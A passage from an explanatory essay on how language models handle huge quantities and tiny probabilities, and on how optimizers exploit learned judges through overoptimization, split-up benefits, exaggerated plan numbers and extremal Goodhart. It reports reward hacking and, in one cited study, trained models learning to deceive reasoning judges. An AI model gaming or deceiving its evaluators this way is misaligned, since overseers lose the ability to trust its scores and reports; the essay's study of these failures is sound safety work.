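which makes the game exactly as good as a certain $4. It is more realistic to take the logarithm of the player's total wealth. Someone with $100 should then pay up to about $7.80 to play, and someone with $10,000 up to about $14.20, or roughly one more dollar for each doubling of wealth. (A logarithm has no ceiling, so a game whose prizes grew much faster would again be worth an infinite amount.)

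### What 28 models would pay

In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) described the game to 28 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, and asked for the most they would pay to play. The models had to answer with a single number, mostly without reasoning first. The researchers used two settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and took each model's median bid.

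At a temperature of 0, 25 models gave finite bids, with a median of $20. At 0.7, 26 models did, with a median of $10. These look like cautious human bids, but $10 and $20 were also the first two examples in the prompt's formatting instructions. The examples can't fully explain the bids, because a second version of the prompt left them out and still produced medians of $10 at a temperature of 0 and $20 at 0.7.

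The second version also asked each model to calculate the expected payoff before bidding, and 23 of the 28 still gave a finite bid. Huang and colleagues had already excluded 18 other models, including two versions of Llama 3 70B, that couldn't calculate it correctly. So most of the models could calculate that the expected payoff was infinite and still bid a finite amount, as Bernoulli's theory recommends.

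### More money for a worse game

A model with a stable attitude to risk should also give sensible bids when the game changes slightly. In one variation, the game ends after 20 tosses. If all 20 land tails, the player still wins 2<sup>20</sup> dollars, or $1,048,576. The 20 tosses on which heads could first appear add $1 each to the expected payoff, and the all-tails result adds another dollar, for a total of $21. (If all tails paid nothing, the total would be $20.)

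Most models bid exactly $21. At a temperature of 0, Huang and colleagues placed 25 of the 28 models in a category that includes this bid but also infinite or impossible answers. At 0.7, they placed 26 models in it.

A bid of $21 for the shortened game makes sense for a judge that cares only about average payouts, but not if the same judge bids $10 for the full game. Suppose someone plays both games with the same coin tosses. If heads comes within 20 tosses, the two games pay the same. If it doesn't, the shortened game pays about $1 million and the full game pays at least $2 million. The full game never pays less, so by dominance it is worth at least as much, whatever the player's attitude to risk. If the player values a prize by its logarithm, as Bernoulli proposed, the two games are worth the same to within a thousandth of a cent.

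Huang and colleagues don't list each model's pair of bids, but their totals show that this mistake was common. At a temperature of 0.7, at least 13 of the 28 models bid $10 or less for the full game, and only two models' bids for the shortened game fell outside the $21 category. At least 11 models therefore seem to have bid more than twice as much for the worse game. Reasonable doubt that anyone could pay the full game's largest prizes wouldn't justify this, because the full game would be worth as much as the shortened one even if the player could never collect more than $1,048,576.

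The bids also imply very different treatment of small chances. A bidder that used the average payoff but ignored every chance below one in 1,024 would count only the first ten tosses and bid $10 for the full game. A bid of $21 for the shortened game requires giving full weight to every chance, including two results that each have a probability of about one in a million. Rather than treating small chances in both ways, a model probably calculates the expected payoff when it is finite and otherwise gives a number that looks reasonable.

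### Repeated play and wealth

The models also tended to bid the maximum when the prompt implied one. In another variation, a model had $10,000 and could play 100 times for the same fee each time, so it could afford at most $100 per play. At a temperature of 0, 15 models went straight to that limit, and 13 did at 0.7. A player who paid $100 each time would have less than a 2% chance of getting the $10,000 back. (The number 100 was the third example in the formatting instructions, which may have contributed.)

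Huang and colleagues also told models that they had either $100 or $10,000, without mentioning repeated play. At both temperatures, 13 models gave extreme answers, such as bidding everything they had. Someone who bid $10,000 would win it back in about one play in 8,000. At least ten of these 13 models had given a finite bid when the prompt didn't mention wealth. Only five models bid moderately more when they had more money, as Bernoulli's theory recommends. The other ten responded to wealth weakly or not at all.

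Another variation gave the model a job in Washington (sorting farm products, nursing or managing computer systems) but no stated income. Only four models at a temperature of 0, and six at 0.7, bid more when the job typically paid more. This is weak evidence against the other models. Even if wealth were proportional to pay, bids under Bernoulli's theory would rise by less than $3 from the lowest-paid job to the highest-paid one, and answering in round numbers could easily hide that difference.

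Adding "Imagine you are a human" to the prompt raised the number of human-like patterns from 13 to 27 out of 112 combinations of model and variation, at a temperature of 0. But Huang and colleagues based their idea of a human-like pattern on earlier research and didn't give the same prompts to people. Being human-like is also not a standard of coherence, because a judge that always maximized the average payoff would be perfectly consistent but would count as unlike a human.

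### Does instruction tuning make bids more consistent?

Huang and colleagues compared three of Alibaba's Qwen base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Instruction tuning is a form of post-training that teaches a model to follow instructions. At a temperature of 0, the tuned version bid less than the base model in 25 of 48 comparisons, the same in 18 and more in 5. At a temperature of 0.7, it bid less in 20 and more in 10.

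The tuned models' patterns of bids across the variations improved less. At a temperature of 0, extreme patterns, such as bidding all of one's wealth, fell from 17 to 8 of the 42, but most patterns stayed in the same category. The number that became more human-like is 10 in the paper's text and 12 in its table. Instruction tuning may therefore make a model sound more cautious without making its attitude to risk more consistent.

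These comparisons come from only three pairs of models, so the counts make the evidence look stronger than it is. In the third pair, the model used as the base lacks the "Base" label that the other two have, so it may already have had some post-training.

### Comparing a gamble with its possible results

Mazeika and colleagues tested the expected utility property, which allows any attitude to risk as long as the model applies it consistently. They added gambles, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing, to their list of outcomes. They used the model's choices to fit a utility for each gamble, then compared it with the gamble's expected utility.

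The average gap between the two figures was smaller for models that scored higher on a test of general knowledge. The same was true of gambles with no stated probabilities. For instance, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was close to the average utility for the individual candidates, weighted by each candidate's chance of winning. These results are better evidence of a consistent attitude than a low bid in one game, but they come from ordinary odds, and the paper spells out the probabilities only for the 50–50 gamble.

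Mistakes at extreme odds would also be hard to detect with this method. The fitted utilities run from about −3 to 3, so a one-in-a-million chance of moving from the worst outcome to the best changes expected utility by only 0.000006. A model that ignored this chance would score almost the same as one that weighed it correctly.

In a related experiment, Mazeika and colleagues used pairs of starting points and results, such as working hard and winning a promotion, with probabilities such as 70% and 20%. More capable models tended to value the starting points according to where they were likely to lead. But this pattern disappeared when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely. The models' utilities may therefore depend on what usually happens in the world, which is little help in weighing a one-in-a-billion chance.

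### Probability weighting

Prospect theory offers a different account, in which people act as if small chances were larger than they are, and moderate and large chances smaller. *Goal-Oriented Semantic Resource Allocation with Cumulative Prospect Theoretic Agents* (2025) gives two common formulas for the weight *w* that a person puts on a probability *p*:

w(p) = p<sup>δ</sup> / (p<sup>δ</sup> + (1 − p)<sup>δ</sup>)<sup>1/δ</sup>

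w(p) = exp(−γ(−ln p)<sup>θ</sup>)

Each formula leaves probabilities unchanged when its parameters are 1. The table uses δ = 0.61 in the first formula and θ = 0.65 with γ = 1 in the second, which are typical of estimates for people.

| Actual chance | Weight, first formula | Weight, second formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.055 | 0.067 |
| 1 in a million | 0.0002 | 0.004 |
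| 1 in a billion | 0.000003 | 0.0008 |

A researcher who tested only one-in-ten chances could hardly tell the two formulas apart. At one in a billion, the first formula gives a weight about 3,000 times the true probability, and the second gives about 240 times as much weight as the first.

Extending such a curve can also produce absurd results. In the St. Petersburg game, the first formula makes the weight on toss *n* shrink roughly as 2<sup>−0.61n</sup>, while the value of the prize, with the standard human exponent of 0.88, grows as 2<sup>0.88n</sup>. Later tosses add more and more value, so the formula implies that the game is worth an infinite amount to people, who in fact bid little to play it.

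Researchers have started to fit these curves to language models. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), which compares reasoning models with conversational ones, and *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) both use a weighting function with a single parameter. That parameter is estimated from a model's choices, so it can be used to predict how the model treats very small probabilities only if some of those choices involved them.

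In Marks and Vollberg's experiment, prospect theory best fitted the choices of eight of the nine models. One reason is that most models preferred a guaranteed amount to a gamble with the same expected value; they took the gamble in only 11% to 38% of such cases. But choices about a 50% chance of winning a few pounds can't show how much weight a model would put on a tiny chance.

A model's attitude to risk may also depend on the wording of the choice. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) gave five models the same decision in a range of scenarios and in purely mathematical form. It concluded that both the description of the scenario and the framing of the options as gains or losses matter. If so, a weighting curve measured with lottery tickets might not apply to medical treatments, even at the same odds.

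### Training models to act on their own probabilities

Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, tried to teach six small models, with 2 to 12 billion parameters, to make consistent decisions under risk. In one example, a college must decide whether to offer extra support to a student who might drop out. Unnecessary support costs 100, and failing to prevent a dropout costs 1,000. Offering support has the lower expected cost if the chance of dropping out is at least

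100 / (100 + 1,000) = 0.091

Yamin and colleagues asked each model for the probability five times without mentioning any costs, and averaged the answers. They then presented the same facts with different costs and in eight kinds of wording, such as insurance or betting. They trained the model to repeat its original probability and choose the action that followed from it. The training aimed at consistency rather than accuracy, since the examples didn't teach the model what had actually happened to the student.

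Before training, a quarter to a half of the model's decisions contradicted the probability it gave in the same answer, at least when it answered without reasoning. The probabilities also shifted by about 0.16 to 0.24 beyond random variation once the costs appeared. This is a mistake, because the cost of support is not evidence of whether the student will drop out.

Training the models to answer directly reduced both problems in every group of test questions. The improvement in decisions carried over well to new subjects. In five of the six models, the error rate on new subjects was within three percentage points of the rate on familiar ones, and in the sixth it was lower. The improvement carried over less well to new kinds of wording. When Yamin and colleagues left a whole class of wordings out of training, the models still got 16% to 43% of the decisions in that class wrong.

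Training with written reasoning worked better for most models. Three of them made mistakes in fewer than 2% of decisions with familiar wording. But on unfamiliar classes of wording, three models did worse than they had before training, when they were simply asked to reason. They seem to have learned to handle particular kinds of question better than they learned the general rule.

Yamin and colleagues also replaced one or both costs in some questions with irrelevant details. Before training, the models identified what was missing in only 11% to 43% of cases when answering directly. After training, five of the six were right at least 93% of the time. This ability could be useful in a judge, since the description of a plan may well omit what happens if the plan fails.

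The experiment included no extreme probabilities. One mistake was never more than ten times as bad as the other, so the lowest probability that justified acting was one in 11. If a missed disaster were a billion times as bad as a false alarm, that threshold would be about one in a billion. Even in the best results after training, the models' probabilities shifted by about 0.02 when the models were told how bad each mistake was. That shift is 20 million times the one-in-a-billion threshold. The shifts might be smaller for probabilities close to zero, but Yamin and colleagues' averages don't show whether they are.

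### Chances below one in a million

Among published experiments, the St. Petersburg game appears to come closest to testing models on chances below one in a million. Its largest prizes are that unlikely, but a model gives one bid for the whole game, so researchers can't isolate the weight the model puts on any single prize. They would have to offer one unlikely prize at a time and vary both its size and its probability.

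There also seems to be no published test of how models respond to Pascal's mugging. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, consider the mugging a deeper problem than the St. Petersburg game. If a model refused to pay the mugger, it would be hard to tell whether it gave little weight to tiny chances or had recognized a famous puzzle or an obvious scam. A better test would describe a research programme with the same odds and number of lives at stake, and check whether the model's answer changed.

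Even then, the stakes would be imaginary. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) points out that people become more risk-averse when real payoffs grow, but not when hypothetical ones do, and that it is debatable whether a model treats such a task as hypothetical. A model's answers about imaginary prizes might therefore be a poor guide to how it would judge a plan someone intended to carry out.

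## How could an optimizer exploit errors that appear only at extreme scale?

A judge that is slightly wrong about large numbers would do little harm if people asked it only about ordinary plans, but it becomes dangerous when an optimizer uses its scores to search through plans of every size. Testers check the judge at ordinary quantities, where its error is too small to notice. The error grows with the quantity, and a strong optimizer can reach quantities at which the error determines which plan scores highest. Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which this happened with numbers of beings, so the concern rests on arithmetic, experiments with other kinds of error, and recent theory.

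### A judge that chooses well up to ten million

Suppose helping *N* beings has a true value of *N*, and a judge gives it a score of *N*<sup>0.9</sup>. The score is too low by a factor of 2 at 1,000 beings and by a factor of 10 at ten billion. This example assumes that value is proportional to *N*, but a judge could deviate in a similar way from any other correct curve. An exponent of 0.9 would be good by current standards. Marks and Vollberg found exponents that high only when a model rated small sums of money side by side.

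Suppose an optimizer can either help ten billion beings or restore forest worth two billion on the same scale. The judge values the forest correctly but scores helping the beings at only one billion, so the optimizer restores the forest and achieves a fifth of the value it could have.

The same judge makes the right choice when the numbers are smaller. If the options are helping 1,000 beings and restoring forest worth 200, it scores them 501 and 200. With a million beings and forest worth 200,000, the scores are about 251,000 and 200,000. It first makes the wrong choice at 5<sup>10</sup> beings, or about 9.8 million. A tester could offer this trade at every scale up to a million without seeing a mistake.

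In general, if helping the beings is *r* times as good as the alternative and the judge's exponent is ρ, the judge starts to choose wrongly when the number of beings reaches

r<sup>1/(1 − ρ)</sup>

The table shows this threshold for three exponents.

| Judge's exponent | Helping is twice as good | 5 times as good | 10 times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 3 | 13 | 39 |
| 0.9 | 1,024 | 9.8 million | 10 billion |
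| 0.99 | 10<sup>30</sup> | 8 × 10<sup>69</sup> | 10<sup>100</sup> |

An exponent of 0.37, the highest that Marks and Vollberg found for separate ratings, would cause mistakes with only a few dozen beings, so almost any test would catch it. An exponent of 0.99 would cause mistakes only at numbers that probably no optimizer could ever reach. The errors to worry about come from exponents in between, and they appear at the smallest numbers in trades between options of nearly equal value.

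Even if the judge were rescaled to be exactly right at 1,000 beings, its score for ten billion would still be about five times too low. Letting the optimizer mix the two plans doesn't help much either. If it can trade five beings helped for one unit of forest, the highest-scoring mixture helps about 3.4 million beings and puts the rest into forest.

### Worse than doing nothing

The forest plan still leaves the world two billion units better off. Insensitivity to harm can do much more damage. Suppose that restoring the forest would also injure ten billion beings, with a true harm of one unit each, and that the judge applies the same exponent to harms. The judge then scores the injuries at −1 billion and the whole plan at +1 billion. The true total is −8 billion, so the judge approves a plan that is far worse than doing nothing.

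Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) formalize this distinction in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. They note that most theory measures how far a result falls short of the best possible one, and that this measure can't separate disappointing results from disastrous ones. They use two other reference points. The baseline value is what people would get if nobody deployed the system. The orthogonal value is what they would get from a very simple course of events unrelated to anything they want. In the computer game Minecraft, for example, such a course of events might leave randomly placed blocks where a city would otherwise have stood. A result is catastrophic to degree η if it falls at least a fraction η of the way from the baseline to the orthogonal value. The first forest plan stays above the baseline, so it isn't catastrophic to any degree. The one that injures ten billion beings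 falls below it, and how catastrophic it is depends on the gap between the baseline and the orthogonal value.

### When the error does no harm

If every plan provides a guaranteed amount of the same good, an exponent of 0.9 doesn't change the choice, because the plan that helps the most beings still scores highest.

The error starts to matter when the judge trades one good against another, as with the forest, or evaluates gambles. In the earlier example, the choice was between helping 1,000 beings for certain and a gamble on helping ten billion. A judge with proportional values accepts the gamble when the chance of success is above about one in ten million, but this judge accepts it only above about five in ten million. At four in ten million, it chooses to help 1,000 beings for certain over a gamble that would help 4,000 on average. A cautious person might do the same, but this judge would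 do it only because it undercounts the ten billion.

### Splitting one benefit into many

The error also matters when someone adds up scores. A large plan may be too long for a judge to read at once, so a developer might total the judge's scores for each part. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, also usually adds up rewards over time.

Suppose a judge scores each benefit as ln(*N*), where *N* is the number of people helped. Researchers have fitted this kind of curve to models' choices between lives. Helping one million people scores 13.8. If the optimizer presents them as 1,000 groups of 1,000, each group scores 6.908, for a total of 6,908. The total is 500 times as high, although the same people get the same help.

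The optimizer could raise the total further, to about 366,000, by listing people in groups of three, which is the best size. Listing them individually would score nothing, because ln(1) is 0. The optimizer could also help far fewer people and still score higher than a plan that helps a million together, since thirteen groups of three, or 39 people, score 14.3.

Combining harms into one entry reduces the penalty. A thousand separate entries, each for injuries to 1,000 people, would subtract 6,908 points, but a single entry for a million injured people subtracts 13.8. An optimizer would therefore learn to list benefits separately and group harms together.

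An exponent of 0.9 is much less vulnerable, since splitting a benefit into 1,000 equal groups only doubles the score. But any value curve that flattens out rewards splitting to some extent. This objection doesn't apply to philosophers who think each extra person adds less value, because they would apply the curve once, to the whole population. A judge could do that too if it scored each group by how much it adds to all the others, but it would then have to track the whole plan, which scoring the parts separately was meant to avoid.

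### A judge ruled by the largest number

A judge can also be too sensitive to quantity. If it values helping N beings at N^1.1 instead of N, it overstates the value of helping ten billion beings by a factor of 10. It would then prefer helping them to a different good that is worth nine times as much and that it values correctly.

The problem gets much worse if the judge takes its numbers from a plan's description. Suppose the judge multiplies the number of beings helped by the probability of success, and never puts that probability below one in a trillion. A plan that is certain to help ten billion beings then loses to any plan described as helping more than 10<sup>22</sup>. Among plans described this way, the one with the largest number wins, whether or not it could work. This is a form of Pascal's mugging, but the optimizer doesn't need to intend any deception, because a search that keeps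 whatever scores highest will keep the exaggerations.

If a judge gives too little weight to billions, developers who train it to give them more may also make it give more weight to false claims about billions.

### Extremal Goodhart

These are examples of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this can happen.

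The simplest case is regressional Goodhart. If a judge's score is the true value plus random noise, the plan with the highest score probably has both a high true value and an error that raised its score. It will tend to be worse than its score suggests, but still better than most other plans.

Extremal Goodhart matters more for large numbers. It happens when choosing the highest scores leads to situations unlike those in which people compared the score with the truth. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two forms. In one, the judge has learned a simplified relationship that is nearly correct over the range it learned from, such as a curve that leaves out terms too small to notice there. The judge with an exponent of 0.9 is an example. It scores a plan for 1,000 beings about 1.87 times as high as a plan for 500, when the correct ratio is 2. Testers could find that error through careful measurements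 at ordinary scale and then extrapolate it.

In the other form, the relationship itself changes beyond some point, as when the wind is stronger than a gauge was built to measure. Manheim and Garrabrant write this as

G = M + x if M ≤ a

G = M + y if M > a

where M is the measure and G is the goal. Tests below *a* reveal *x*, but no number of them reveals *y*. A judge that handles millions correctly and confuses billions with trillions would have an error like this, and a curve fitted to its ordinary answers would give no warning. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes a similar point: typical outputs avoid extremal Goodhart, and optimizing too hard leads away from what is typical.

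The damage from selection also depends on how common very large errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a score that equals the true value plus an error. If the errors follow a bell curve, Goodhart's law has only a very weak effect. But if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the true value's, huge errors are more common than huge true values, and among the top-scoring options a higher score goes with a lower true value. When plans involve anywhere from a few beings to billions, an error that grows with the number of beings will have a much thicker tail than a bell curve. Whether that tail is also thicker than the true value's depends on which plans are available.

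### What happens when systems optimize against a learned judge

Researchers have measured this kind of failure in models that judge ordinary text. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of people to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on 90% of the labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized answers against a smaller model and scored the results with the gold model.

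One method was best-of-*n*, which generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score. As *n* grew, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. The gold score followed the curve

R = d(α − βd)

where *d* measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the system's usual ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance all the improvement is gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data up to *n* = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to *n* = 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall with a slightly different formula.

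Under the usual assumptions, random noise alone would make the gold score rise more slowly but never fall, so Gao and colleagues think extremal Goodhart is the main cause of the fall. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem. A penalty for moving too far from the original answers only had the same effect as stopping the optimization earlier.

The experiment measures how far a judge departs from the gold model that supplied its training labels, which limits what it can show about scope insensitivity. If people supplied the labels and hardly responded to quantity, a judge could copy them perfectly and still be wrong about ten billion beings. The gold score would keep rising while the true value fell. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out differences between what labellers choose and what people intend.

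Later work has found the same pattern. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports overoptimization in training with reward models, in training directly on preferences, and in selection among finished answers. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model was trained on a score that rewarded surface features such as citations and legal jargon. The score rose from −0.5 to +1.7 during training, while the true reward stayed near zero. Training also pushed the model's answers towards the maximum length, the most extreme point available.

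A more accurate judge isn't always safer to optimize against. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained judge models to agree with a larger reference judge about short stories. Judges that reasoned before answering agreed with it more often on a fixed set of stories than judges that answered immediately. But in seven of eight comparisons, story-writing models trained with the judges that answered immediately reached higher peak ratings from the reference judge.

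Training raised the accuracy of one reasoning judge from 60% to 83%. A writer trained with the improved judge reached a chess-style rating of 803, then fell to 501. By then, a writer trained with the unimproved judge was at 542. The two kinds of judge also differed in how they were trained, and a limited follow-up with another reference judge was inconclusive. Still, the results suggest that doing well on a fixed set of ordinary cases is not enough reason to trust a judge.

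*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows why some errors are harder to notice than others. It uses a tiny model with a handful of possible outputs, so every true value is known. The average true value starts at 0.31. When the judge overrates bad outputs that are initially rare, moderate optimization raises the average to about 0.67, but stronger optimization brings it down to 0.40. Picking the highest-scoring output from more and more samples eventually brings it close to 0.10. When the judge instead overrates a bad output that is already common, the average falls from the start. Errors in judging plans that involve ten billion beings are more like the first kind, because such plans are rare at first and the early results would look like success.

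### Proxies that pass almost any test

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) examine how much a test of an AI's values can guarantee. In their model, people have a true value for every possible state of the world, and an AI has its own value function, which has to pass a test before anyone deploys it. The AI then optimizes the world, and as its power grows without limit, the probability concentrates on the states it values most. They call its value function catastrophic if this always drives the expected true value down to the lowest possible level.

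In one version, the world is continuous and bounded, and all values lie between 0 and 1. The test samples states and requires the AI's values to be within some tolerance of the true ones nearly all the time. Cross and colleagues prove that however strict the test is, short of perfection, some catastrophic value function passes it. The proof starts with the true values, adjusts a few of them slightly, and adds a very thin spike at the worst state so that this state looks best. If the spike is thin enough, the test almost never samples it, but a sufficiently strong optimizer finds it.

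This result shows only that such a function exists. Cross and colleagues say that it isn't particularly natural and that they haven't shown how likely training is to produce one. It would be strange for training to produce a judge that was right about everything except one disastrous state.

Another of their results is closer to the problem with large numbers, because it covers errors that seem much more likely. Here the AI values all the same goods as people and always prefers more of each, but it may trade them at different rates, like the judge that undercounts beings but values forest correctly. Such an optimizer will reach the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which nobody can increase one good without reducing another. Cross and colleagues prove that, if the possible outcomes are bounded, each point on the frontier can be reached by an optimizer with some value function of this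 kind, including the point people like least. In their example, a restaurant's AI values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, yet it could sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

The theorem also limits how bad the result can be. In the choice between helping ten billion beings and restoring forest worth two billion, the worst point on the frontier is worth two billion, so no judge of this kind could do worse. The judge with an exponent of 0.9 lands very close to that point. Whether such a loss is tolerable depends on what the optimizer can do and on how much people dislike the worst efficient outcome.

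### Could the judge just calculate?

Explicit calculation is probably the best available remedy for simple undercounting. A judge that multiplied the number of beings by the value of helping one of them wouldn't make the error in the forest example. Some models already calculate well when they choose between gambles for small sums of money, and training on expected costs has made small models' decisions more consistent, at least with familiar wording.

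But a judge can do the arithmetic correctly and still be wrong about how value should grow with the number of beings. It also needs true inputs. If an optimizer writes the description of a plan and exaggerates a number, the score will reflect the exaggeration even if the judge calculates perfectly.

Judges that reason can also fail under optimization in ways that are hard to see. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained judges to imitate a stronger "gold-standard" judge, then used them to train other models. With judges that didn't reason, the training score rose and the gold-standard score eventually fell, as in the experiment by Gao and colleagues. With reasoning judges, the gold-standard score became very high because the trained models had learned to deceive judges, including the gold-standard one, whose instructions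 contained a rule against such answers. The same strategy also deceived GPT-4.1, which rated a small model's creative writing above that of much stronger models. These results show that reasoning doesn't make a judge safe to optimize against, but not that a judge would miscalculate with large quantities, since none of the tasks involved them.

### Would an optimizer ever reach such outcomes?

An optimizer's limited reach is a good reason not to worry about many uses of judges. No current system can choose between helping ten billion beings and restoring an enormous forest, and an optimizer that books hotel rooms never will be able to. But the numbers at which errors appear can be fairly low. With an exponent of 0.9, the judge gets a fivefold trade wrong at under ten million beings, fewer than the population of many countries. An optimizer that writes its own descriptions can also name enormous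 numbers without being able to affect anyone.

Developers could limit the search. Cross and colleagues suggest quantilizers, which Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer chooses at random from the top-scoring fraction of plans instead of taking the plan with the highest score. Suppose one ordinary plan in a million exploits an error in the judge. Choosing from the top 1% would then select such a plan at most once in 10,000 times, whatever its score. But the quantilizer also passes over most of the plans that would help the most beings, and if exploitable plans are common, the limit gives little protection. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, a restricted form of optimization ended with a true value of 0.60 when the overrated outputs were rare, but about 0.04 when the judge overrated a common output.

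Stopping optimization early is another option, but in practice there is no gold score to show when to stop. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) lists other methods that reduce overoptimization, such as combining several reward models or lowering uncertain scores. Combining reward models helps most when they make different mistakes. If they all learned the same insensitivity to scale from similar text, they would all give the wrong plan the highest score.

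### Do bounded scores limit the damage?

A scale with a maximum prevents an enormous number from producing an enormous score, so it protects against a judge whose scores are dominated by the largest number. But overoptimization can still happen even when scores are bounded. Liu and colleagues' judges gave scores from 0 to 9, and the theorem about thin spikes applies to values between 0 and 1. Limiting the score also doesn't limit how much people can lose.

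Suppose a language model judge gives a 9 both to a plan that helps a million beings and to one that helps ten billion. An optimizer then needs another way to choose between them. To get finer distinctions, Liu and colleagues averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each, instead of using the single most likely score. With that method, one plan might get 8.97 and the other 8.95, and an optimizer would pursue the higher score even if the difference came only from the wording.

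Adding scores also removes the protection. A plan that can score at most 9 points when judged whole can score up to 9,000 if the optimizer presents it in 1,000 parts. On a scale from −50 to +50, a harm to ten billion beings can subtract at most 50 points, so two ordinary benefits worth 30 points each would outweigh it.
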